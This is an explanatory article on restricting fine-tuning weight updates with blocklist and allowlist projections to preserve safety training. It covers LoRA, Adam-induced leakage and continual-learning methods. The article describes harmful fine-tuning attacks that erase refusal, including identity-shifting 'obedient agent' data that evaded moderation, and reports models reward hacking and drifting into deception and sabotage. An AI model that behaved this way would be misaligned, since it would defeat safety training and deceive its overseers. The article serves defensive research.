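# Blocklist and allowlist constraints on weight updates during fine-tuning

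## How fine-tuning changes a model and can undo its safety training

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job or to give it a particular style. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. Developers of chat models have usually already trained them to decline requests for help with crime, weapons and the like. What the model learned from that safety training is stored in the same weights, so fine-tuning can overwrite it.

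Researchers have therefore tried to restrict how the weights can change. A blocklist constraint removes the part of a weight change that lies along listed bad or protected directions and keeps the rest. An allowlist constraint keeps only the part that lies along listed trusted directions, so unlike a blocklist, it removes any change along an unlisted direction.

### Weights, gradients and training steps

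A language model is a stack of layers, each made up mostly of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers called weights. The model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each matrix multiplies a vector to produce a new one. Some matrices belong to attention, the part of a layer that carries information from one token to another, and others belong to the MLP modules, which process each token separately. The "8B" in a name such as Llama-3.1-8B means the model has about eight billion weights.

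Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with the answers the trainer wants. It aims to reduce the loss, which is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Most runs use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the step may not point exactly opposite to the gradient.

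An update is the difference between the weights before and after a single training step or a whole run. It has a length and a direction. Suppose a matrix had only two weights, and a run raised the first by 0.3 and lowered the second by 0.1. A run that raised the first by 0.6 and lowered the second by 0.2 would have gone twice as far in the same direction. A matrix in a real model with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million weights, and so nearly 17 million independent directions. Any list short enough to write down therefore omits almost all of them.

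### LoRA, and ranking an update's directions by size

Much of the work on constrained updates uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the memory and compute needed for fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B might be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of what full fine-tuning of W would train. B starts at zero, so the update BA does too.

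The shared inner dimension, 16 here, is the rank. It limits how many independent directions the update can have, because BA is a sum of 16 pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the incoming vector and adds one pattern to the outgoing vector. Even a very small rank can work well. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 to translate questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language that was not in the model's original training data.

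A constraint on weight updates that was tested with LoRA may not carry over to full fine-tuning, or vice versa. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity or when it adapted only the attention matrices. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, even when they perform equally well.

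Singular value decomposition reveals that structure. It rewrites any matrix, including an update, as a sum of simple pieces like those in LoRA. Each piece has an input pattern it responds to, an output pattern it adds, and a strength, called its singular value. Unlike LoRA, the decomposition requires the input patterns to be at right angles to one another, and likewise the output patterns, and it orders the pieces from the largest change to the smallest. If an update has three pieces with strengths 9, 2 and 0.1, the first accounts for about 95% of the update's squared length, so keeping only that piece gives a short description of the update.

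This ranking is one way to list the directions in an update. Hu and colleagues compared the decompositions of a rank-8 and a rank-64 run from the same starting model. They found that the top direction overlapped strongly between the runs while the others mostly did not, and they interpreted the others as mostly training noise. But the ranking is by size, and the largest change is not necessarily the one that matters for safety.

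### What fine-tuning does to refusal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) prompted this line of research with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on datasets ranging from openly harmful to entirely ordinary, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

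| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five training steps on Llama-2. The "obedient agent" examples contained nothing harmful. They taught the model to adopt a new identity that always follows instructions, and none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them.

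Newer models behave similarly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained LoRA adapters on 100 harmful examples for six models of 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model refused at least 91% of harmful requests before the attack and at most 6% afterwards. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for ordinary data. It covers 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned using only benign datasets. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, declined to give instructions on robbing a bank. A version trained for 200 steps on Alpaca began its answer with "Plan the heist", while one trained for as many steps on school maths problems still declined.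 Neither study tested models above 32 billion weights, so it is unclear how far the numbers apply to the largest current systems.

Cao and colleagues have good evidence that such a model can still recognise harmful requests. On each original model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the vectors for harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side, and the drift was larger in the models that complied more. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly damages the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

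I would not lean on the surviving recognition as proof that safety training survives, however.

Lee and colleagues found that "base" models, which have had no safety training, separate the same prompts almost as well, so the ability seems to come from the original training on web text. An engineer also can't tell from a readable internal vector which weight changes to block.

### Four situations

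Studies of constrained fine-tuning draw on four situations, and a defence that works in one can be useless in another.

In the mildest case, an honest customer fine-tunes a model on clean data and its refusal still weakens. The effect depends heavily on the type of data. In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues on seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusal by the 10-point standard in all 21 cases, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did no harm, but the maths set raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, but LoRA's lower rank may not be the only reason, because their LoRA runs changed only the attention matrices. The random seed alone made a difference of up to 26 points.

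Benign fine-tuning can also leave a model safer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models for five passes over each dataset and found that harmful answers usually became more common in the first pass or two and then rarer again. Before training on maths, 27% of Qwen3-4B's answers were harmful; afterwards, 8.5% were. Four of the five datasets were tasks with checkable answers, a type that mostly left refusal intact in the larger study by Cao and colleagues, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Researchers still disagree about why training on unrelated data affects refusal at all. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, attribute it to the curvature of the training loss.

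Harmful data can also get into fine-tuning by accident. A customer of a fine-tuning service might upload a dataset that is a few percent harmful, perhaps because it came from unfiltered chat logs. *Antibody* (2026) describes a provider that controls the whole training process but must handle datasets containing an unknown share of harmful data, whether or not the customer intended it.

A customer who deliberately chooses harmful data may upload the same file as one who includes it by accident. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call the deliberate case a harmful fine-tuning attack and survey it in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. When a defence works, a careless customer does nothing, but an attacker raises the share of harmful examples, rewrites them or looks for an update direction the defence does not cover. An attacker who has downloaded an open model's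 weights runs the training themselves, so no constraint on the training process can be enforced.

Reinforcement learning with a flawed reward involves no harmful examples. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that such scores reduce what people want to a single number or a pass/fail check, and that a model can engage in reward hacking, raising its score without doing the work.

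Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, show how quickly a model can learn to exploit flaws in its reward. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on maths problems that contained a deliberate loophole. Within about 50 steps, the reward used in training reached nearly 0.9. The true reward, measured with the loophole closed, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. The damage may also spread beyond the task. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that models which learned to exploit flaws in their rewards could drift into deception and sabotage.

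### How researchers measure the damage

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is roughly the share that it doesn't. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful when the answer contains none of a list of refusal keywords. Both rates take little compute, but neither measures how harmful the answer is. The harmfulness score that Qi and colleagues used, a 1-to-5 mark from a judge model, is meant to measure this. Some studies instead use a safe/unsafe verdict from a classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard.

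These measures give different results often enough to matter. Lee and colleagues compared explicit refusals with Llama Guard's safety ratings on about 91,000 answers and found a mismatch in more than one in ten. Nearly all the mismatches were answers, such as a lecture on the law, that Llama Guard rated safe but that contained no recognisable refusal.

Judges also misclassify meaningless answers. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard classified many of those letters as unsafe. A keyword count would score all of them as successful attacks. The choice of test questions can also reverse the conclusion. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. Comparisons within a study, with the same questions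 and the same judge, are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

A safety score means little without a measure of task performance, because a constraint that discarded the entire update would preserve all of the model's refusals but teach it nothing. When answers can be checked, the measure is task accuracy. Hsu and colleagues score summaries by word overlap with a reference text and general chat by a GPT-4 rating from 1 to 10. In reinforcement learning, the measure is the true reward, which is not used in training.

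## The two rules written as projections

Both rules split an update into the part inside the subspace spanned by the listed directions and the part outside it. The blocklist rule keeps only the part outside, while the allowlist rule keeps only the part inside.

### The formulas

Write the gradient as a vector g with one entry per weight, and put the listed directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The columns must be orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and stands at right angles to the others. Multiplying g by Uᵀ, which is U with its rows and columns swapped, gives one number per listed direction: the amount of g along it. Multiplying by U turns those numbers back into a vector, UUᵀg, which is the part of g inside the listed subspace. The rules are then:

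- blocklist: g − UUᵀg
- allowlist: UUᵀg

The formulas give the wrong result if the listed directions overlap. Suppose a blocklist holds (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, which are 45 degrees apart. Together they span the plane, so the blocklist should reduce any update to zero. But subtracting the components of g = (1, 0) along the two directions, which are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), leaves (−0.5, −0.5). *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) prevents this with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each direction its components along the earlier ones.

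For a model with eight billion weights, UUᵀ would have 64 quintillion entries, but the projection can be computed without building it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) points out that this takes only one inner product per listed direction and then a weighted sum of those directions.

Farajtabar and colleagues proved that a small enough step along the gradient that remains after blocklisting still lowers the training loss, unless nothing remains. Their argument also works for an allowlist, because the inner product of g with the kept part equals the squared length of the kept part. A plain gradient step with learning rate η therefore lowers the loss by about η times that squared length, so squared length is a sensible measure of how much learning a rule permits.

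### An allowlist is a blocklist on the complement

Let V be an orthonormal basis of the complement, the subspace of all directions at right angles to the listed ones. The parts of g inside and outside the listed subspace add up to g, so UUᵀg = g − VVᵀg. An allowlist on U (the left side) is therefore the same operation as a blocklist on V (the right side). For example, with four weights, allowing only the fourth is the same as blocking the first three.

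An allowlist requires someone to identify the trusted directions, and a blocklist requires someone to identify the bad ones. An engineer who lists 16 out of 4,096 directions for either rule has usually not examined the other 4,080, which an allowlist forbids and a blocklist permits.

Trusted directions can be much easier to identify than harmful ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AsFT* that purely harmful directions are hard to find because harmful data and model architectures vary so much. Subtracting the weights before safety training from the weights after it gives the direction in which that training moved them, provided the developer has released the earlier model. Yang and colleagues therefore treat everything at right angles to that direction as potentially harmful. This is a blocklist in form, but it is defined using the trusted direction.

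The same list of directions can serve both rules. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) takes the main directions of the alignment matrix, the weight change made by safety training, and tests both keeping only those directions and removing them. Moving further along a direction that safety training used might be harmless, which is a reason to allow it. But if refusal depends on the weights along that direction, any movement there might overwrite refusal. For this reason, *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) blocks the directions to which safe answers are most sensitive.

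### The parallel with computer security

Computer security has long faced a version of this choice. A default-permit system grants every request that no rule forbids, and a default-deny system refuses every request that no rule allows. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended default-deny under the name "fail-safe defaults" and credited the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. Levchenko's university security course, *CSE 127*, was still teaching it from the original page in 2017.

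Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that the designers of a large system will always consider some objects inadequately, so the default determines what happens to those objects. People also soon notice a faulty permission rule, because it tends to refuse something legitimate, but a faulty exclusion rule tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

An allowlist on weight updates is default-deny and a blocklist is default-permit. The security argument for default-deny supports allowlists only partly, because a user who is locked out of a file complains, but when a model fails to learn a skill, the trainer notices only if the evaluation covers that skill.

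Denying by default is also not always safe. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, argues that the principle may no longer be sufficient for connected devices, cars and planes. Similarly, an allowlist in fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged along every unlisted direction, which is safe only if those weights were already good. If a run is meant to repair a flaw and the repair requires a change along an unlisted direction, the allowlist preserves the flaw.

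### A worked example

For example, a model with four weights might have the gradient (3, 2, 2, 1). The first weight controls a known failure, so it is on the blocklist. The fourth is trusted, so it is on the allowlist. The second and third are on neither list. Changing the second would cause a failure that nobody anticipated, and changing the third would teach the model a useful skill.

| Weight | Gradient | After blocklist | After allowlist |
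|---|---|---|---|
| 1: known failure | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: unlisted failure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3: unlisted skill | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4: trusted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared length | 18 | 9 | 1 |

The blocklist keeps half of the gradient's squared length and the allowlist keeps one eighteenth. These fractions overstate how much useful gradient the rules remove, since some of what they remove is harmful. The useful entries, the third and fourth, contribute 5 to the original squared length. The blocklist keeps all of that contribution and the allowlist keeps a fifth.

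The blocklist lets both unlisted changes through, and the allowlist stops both. Neither projection can distinguish the two changes, because it uses only the list and the gradient, and in this example the two unlisted entries are equal. To stop the failure and keep the skill, someone would have to identify which change is which, then add the failure to the blocklist or the skill to the allowlist.

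### How much of an update survives

Output directions are the patterns that an update can add to a matrix's output. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, a random update spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over 4,096 directions. An allowlist of 16 directions therefore keeps 16/4,096 of the squared length, or 0.39%, and a blocklist of the same 16 keeps the other 99.6%.

Updates from actual fine-tuning aren't random, but the estimate can still be close. Ponkshe and colleagues measured what share of fine-tuning updates' squared length lay inside subspaces taken from safety training. That share rose in proportion to the subspace's rank, as it did for random subspaces, with both useful and harmful training data.

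An allowlist that keeps 0.39% of an update's squared length leaves the update one sixteenth as long, because length is the square root of squared length. A blocklist that removes the same 0.39% leaves it 99.8% as long. Some allowlists shrink updates further. Deng and colleagues, for example, multiply the kept components by weights that add up to one, so with ten equally strong trusted directions, each component would be a tenth as large as under the plain formula.

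A long enough blocklist shrinks updates just as an allowlist does, because the shrinking depends on how many directions remain permitted. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) protects the top 99% of each matrix's own singular directions on both the input and output sides. A random update would keep about 1% of 1% of its squared length, or one part in 10,000.

This makes a simple comparison hard to interpret. Suppose a model fine-tuned with an allowlist refuses more harmful requests than one fine-tuned without it. The listed directions may be safer than the others, or the model's weights may just have changed much less. A lower learning rate would also have reduced the change, without any list.

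A norm-matched control distinguishes between the two explanations. It keeps the update's original direction but shrinks its norm, or length, to what the projection would leave. In the four-weight example, the allowlisted gradient has length 1, so the control divides (3, 2, 2, 1) by its length, √18, to get roughly (0.71, 0.47, 0.47, 0.24). The shrunken update still contains both the known failure and the unlisted one. If a model trained this way is as safe and as capable as the allowlisted model, the list contributed nothing beyond a smaller step.

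A second control projects onto a random subspace and then rescales the result to the same length. It tests whether these particular directions matter, or whether restricting the update to any small subspace would have the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses both controls. *PreSO* (2026), which applies the idea to corrections of a model's internal vectors, cautions that even when the lengths match, later steps in its training process make the complete training signals differ.

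### Choices in applying either rule

An engineer can project each gradient, each optimiser step, or the total weight change at the end of the run. Ponkshe and colleagues project the total change, which takes little compute and works on a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. But this removes part of an update whose parts were trained to work together. When the projection is applied throughout the run, each new gradient is computed at the constrained weights, so training can partly compensate for the forbidden directions by using the permitted ones.

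A projection can also apply to either side of a weight matrix. If ΔW is the update to a matrix, UUᵀΔW is an allowlist on the output side, because it limits which patterns the update can add to the output. Multiplying on the right gives ΔW(I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and V now holds chosen input directions. This update has no effect on inputs along those directions. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an input-side projection to keep the update from changing a layer's output on a set of harmful prompts. The input directions that those prompts do not use form their null space.

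Chavan and colleagues project the update on both its input and output sides. This splits it into four blocks, since the input and output directions can each be protected or free. They keep only the block that maps free input directions to free output directions. The updated matrix therefore maps every protected input to the same output as before, and the update adds nothing along any protected output direction.

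Zhu, Jiang and colleagues subtract only a fraction α of the blocked part, using g − αUUᵀg with α = 0.5. In the worked example, that would leave (1.5, 2, 2, 1). Guo and colleagues vary the fraction by layer, removing more where safety appears to depend most on the weights.

Yang and colleagues instead soften an allowlist by adding λ‖(I − UUᵀ)ΔW‖² to the training loss, a penalty that grows with the square of the distance moved along unlisted directions. If the task gradient keeps pushing a forbidden weight the same way, removing half of each step only halves the speed at which the weight drifts, whereas the penalty stops the drift once its gradient cancels the task's. With a constant task gradient of 2 and λ = 1, the weight would settle one unit from where it started.

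Finally, the plain formulas ignore sign. If the first entry of the example gradient were −3, the step would move the model away from the known failure, and the blocklist would remove that improvement too. An allowlist likewise lets the model move backwards along a trusted direction. A conditional rule avoids this by projecting only when an update conflicts with something worth protecting. *UP-MOPD* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule when combining several specialist models into one. It estimates whether a proposed step would raise the loss in any specialist's domain. If not, it leaves the step unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that removes the predicted increase.

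### How Adam can undo a projection

With plain gradient descent, projecting the gradient and projecting the step give the same result, because the step is the gradient multiplied by a single number. Adam breaks this equivalence because it rescales each weight's step separately, dividing a running average of the weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been.

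Suppose a model has two weights, the only allowed direction is (2, 1)/√5, and the gradient is (3, −1). The allowlist splits the gradient into (2, 1), which it keeps, and (1, −2), which it discards. Adam then receives (2, 1). On the first step, it divides the first entry by 2 and the second by 1, which gives (1, 1) before it multiplies by the learning rate and reverses the sign. This result does not lie along (2, 1), and one tenth of its squared length lies along the forbidden direction (1, −2). The same error persists in later steps because all later projected gradients are also multiples of (2, 1), so Adam keeps producing multiples of (1, 1).

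Projecting after Adam removes the leak. The part of (1, 1) along the allowed direction (2, 1) is (1.2, 0.6).

The four-weight example avoids this problem because each listed direction is a single weight, and rescaling a zero leaves a zero, but directions in real models mix many weights. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives an upper bound on the leak that grows as Adam's scaling becomes more uneven and is zero when the scaling is uniform. AdamW, a common variant, adds another source of leakage because it also shrinks all weights slightly toward zero at each step, regardless of the list. Guo and colleagues project gradients and train with AdamW, so both effects can occur in their method. Farajtabar and colleagues avoided both by using plain gradient descent.

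Chavan and colleagues measured how large the leak can be by fine-tuning a model with half a billion weights for 60 Adam steps on eight examples, with 99% of singular directions protected. Every version learned the examples almost perfectly, so the differences are in the side effects.

| What they projected | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
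| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient only | 69% | 0.72 |
| Gradient and Adam's step | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's step only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting the gradient alone left 69% of the change where it was not supposed to be. Surprisingly, the method in the third row had no leak but did more damage than the one in the second. Step size may explain this. Adam scales a small projected gradient back up to a step of normal size, whereas projecting an ordinary Adam step leaves a small one. The experiment used a deliberately easy task on one small model, so it shows that a large leak is possible but does not estimate the leak in other runs.

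Projecting the final step has its own drawback, because the guarantee that Farajtabar and colleagues proved no longer applies. For example, with the same allowed direction, the gradient (1, −3) has an allowed part of (−0.4, −0.2). On a first step, Adam turns the full gradient into (1, −1), whose allowed part is (0.4, 0.2), which points the opposite way. The projected step stays inside the subspace but raises the loss slightly.

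Other fixes change the optimiser. *ResQAdam* (2026) runs Adam on the gradient's coordinates within the subspace and then maps the result back, so the step stays in the subspace. Ignoring momentum (Adam's averaging over past gradients), the step also never opposes the projected gradient. *Subspace Networks* (2025) makes AdamW's scaling constant along each row of a matrix. This keeps the rows within a chosen subspace, so it suits constraints on the input side. Both methods come from work on making training more efficient, and neither is a safety defence.

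Adam also affects how to build a norm-matched control, because the trainer has to match the length of the weight updates rather than the gradients. If a trainer multiplies every gradient by one sixteenth, Adam's running measure of gradient size shrinks by the same factor, and the updates barely change. A control that shrinks gradients before they reach Adam would therefore be almost identical to ordinary training.

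## Blocked directions in continual learning and machine unlearning

Researchers used blocklist projections to prevent forgetting several years before they applied them to safety training. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks without revisiting the data from earlier ones, and each new task tends to overwrite the skills learned before it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A blocklist against forgetting protects the directions that old skills depend on, which are not themselves harmful.

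Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Some unlearning methods also list protected directions, while related work lists the directions that produce an unwanted behaviour. Both kinds of list go into the same formula, g − UUᵀg, but the first is meant to preserve something in the model and the second is meant to remove something, which is much harder.

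### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

Farajtabar and colleagues built their list from the old tasks' own examples, in a method they called Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD):

1. Train on task A without any restriction.
2. For a sample of task A's examples, compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. This is the pattern of weight changes that would alter the answer fastest.
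3. Make these gradients orthogonal with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, and store them.
4. During task B, subtract from each new loss gradient its component along every stored vector, then take the step.
5. After task B, add gradients from its examples to the list, and continue with task C.

The method stores gradients of the output rather than the loss because the loss gradient is close to zero once the network fits an example well, and so contains little information about which directions to protect. A classifier outputs one score per class, and Farajtabar and colleagues stored only the gradient of the correct class's score, for 200 examples per task.

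Projection protects the output only approximately. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the output changes by ∇f·Δ plus terms that grow with the square of Δ's length. Projection makes ∇f·Δ zero but leaves the squared terms. Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁w₂. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1), so projection permits movement only along (1, −1). Moving to (1.1, 0.9) gives an output of 0.99, an error of 0.01. Moving five times as far, to (1.5, 0.5), gives an output of 0.75, an error of 0.25, which is 25 times as large.

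*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general rule that a projected step with learning rate η changes the loss on an old task by an amount of order η². Halving the step therefore roughly quarters the change. But the proof requires the old task's current gradient to lie in the span of the stored ones, which were computed at the end of the old task. In the example, the gradient at (1.1, 0.9) is (0.9, 1.1), while the list still contains (1, 1). Five small steps along (1, −1) therefore end at (1.5, 0.5), with the same error as one large step. Farajtabar and colleagues accepted this limit because the old data is no longer available to compute new gradients. They found, as one would expect, that large learning rates made their method worse.

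In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved a stronger guarantee for an idealised network, one so wide that its output is a linear function of the weights throughout training. In such a network, OGD leaves the output on every stored example exactly unchanged, however many tasks follow, because the squared terms vanish and the stored gradients never go out of date. They found that OGD protected old tasks less well in smaller networks, where gradients change during training. Even in the ideal case, the theorem covers only examples whose gradients are stored, so covering a whole dataset needs unlimited memory.

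Most tests of OGD use MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST gives the network a different pair of digits in each task, and Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels in a new way for each task. The table shows accuracy on the first and last tasks after training on every task.

| Test | Plain training: first / last task | OGD: first / last task |
|---|---|---|
| Split, 5 tasks (Farajtabar and colleagues) | 88.2% / 99.4% | 98.6% / 99.2% |
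| Permuted, 5 tasks (Farajtabar and colleagues) | 60.6% / 92.4% | 79.5% / 92.4% |
| Split, 5 tasks (Singh and colleagues) | 67.4% / 91.0% | 99.9% / 42.7% |
| Permuted, 3 tasks (Singh and colleagues) | 75.7% / 83.5% | 79.3% / 81.3% |

In the 2019 results, protecting the first task barely reduced accuracy on the last one. Singh and colleagues got very different results in 2026. On Split MNIST, OGD retained the first task almost perfectly but learned the last one so badly that its average accuracy over the five tasks was 68.0%, below the 75.7% of plain training. On Permuted MNIST the two averages were nearly equal, so OGD only improved accuracy on old tasks by reducing it on new ones. Singh and colleagues trained for two passes per task instead of five and used a different network, and either change could have affected the results. I would treat the 2019 figures as evidence of what OGD can do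 in a favourable setup.

Singh and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a conditional rule that compares each new gradient with a random sample of stored ones. The rule accepts the gradient unchanged if it points in much the same direction as any of them, discards it if it opposes them all, and projects it otherwise. On Split MNIST, this kept accuracy on the first task at 93.6% and raised accuracy on the last to 86.8%. Because the rule uses only the best match, an accepted step can still conflict with another stored gradient. An older method that uses no projection and instead penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks averaged 97.0% in the same experiment.

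### Gradient Projection Memory

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found which directions to protect without storing gradients. For a layer that computes Wx, the gradient from one example is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error passed back from later layers. Every row of that gradient is a multiple of x. So if old inputs occupy only a few directions, removing those directions from each row of a new gradient protects the layer's outputs on old inputs.

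After the first task, the method runs a sample of training examples through the network and stores each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions in R by their singular values. The method keeps the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values, typically 95% to 99%. If the singular values were 9, 2 and 0.1, a 95% threshold would keep one direction and a 99% threshold would keep two. The kept directions form the columns of a matrix M, and training on the next task replaces each layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ. After that task, the method collects the new inputs to each layer, subtracts the part that M already covers, and adds the main directions of the remainder to M.

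As with other input-side projections, even a large permitted update leaves the layer's output unchanged for any old input that lies entirely within the stored directions. The next layer then receives the same input as before, so the protection carries through the network. It does not cover the 1% to 5% of the inputs' squared length that the threshold left out, or anything that the sample missed.

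*Learning in the Null Space* (Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth, 2026) puts an upper bound on that leak. The method uses a threshold for how weak a direction must be in the old inputs before training may use it. For any sampled old input, a layer's output changes by at most this threshold times the overall size of the old inputs times the size of the trained update. Instead of projecting updates, the method writes the update as a fixed matrix of permitted directions times a small trainable matrix, so even Adam cannot move the weights outside the permitted subspace. This turns the blocklist into an explicit allowlist of the directions that old inputs barely use.

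Saha and colleagues tested their method on four sequences of image-classification tasks. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks from when the network learned each one to the end of the sequence. Joint training, which uses all the data at once, serves as an upper bound.

| Sequence | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Joint training | Memory full at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
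| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 93.9% | 3 points | 96.7% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 10 tasks | 72.5% | 0 points | 79.6% | about 55% |
| miniImageNet photographs, 20 tasks | 60.4% | 0 points | 69.5% | 76% |
| Five unrelated datasets | 91.2% | 1 point | 91.5% | 78% |

On Permuted MNIST, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) had an average accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 87.2% for experience replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data. OGD's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 14 points, and it needed about 400 times as much memory as experience replay.

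The method forgot nothing but still scored 7 points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and 9 below on miniImageNet, so the whole gap came from learning the tasks less well. Blocked directions may explain part of that, but joint training also has the advantage of more data at once. The tests were lenient too, because the network was told which task each image came from, except on Permuted MNIST. When it had to choose among the classes of all tasks, a method that generates and replays old data did better.

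Later versions mostly loosen the constraint. Pham and colleagues describe one that permits scaled-down movement along protected directions and another that selects the most relevant old tasks and reuses their directions. Their own method had competitive accuracy and less forgetting than comparable projection methods on three image benchmarks. Researchers have also applied the approach to models that combine images and text. In *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026), a system without its projection step averaged 69.0% just after learning each task and 64.9% at the end, so the projection had only about four points of forgetting to prevent.

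### How the room to learn shrinks

Every task adds directions to the list, and neither of the original methods removes any. In the idealised analysis by Abbana Bennani and colleagues, a network with d weights and M independent blocked directions has d − M dimensions left for the next task.

OGD runs out of memory long before it runs out of unblocked directions. The network that Farajtabar and colleagues used had about 89,000 weights, so 200 gradients from each of five tasks would block only about 1% of its directions. But each stored gradient is as large as the network. For a model with eight billion weights, storing 200 gradients per task would take 1.6 trillion numbers per task, and OGD would have to compare every new gradient with all the stored ones. *FOGO* (2026) describes both the storage and the computation as prohibitive for large models.

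Even a small number of blocked directions can prevent learning if they are the ones a new task needs. The network in which OGD's last task reached only 42.7% had about 620,000 weights, so even 5,000 stored gradients would have blocked less than 1% of its directions. The last task may have suffered because distinguishing one pair of digits uses many of the same directions as distinguishing another. The share of directions left free can therefore greatly overstate how much a network can still learn.

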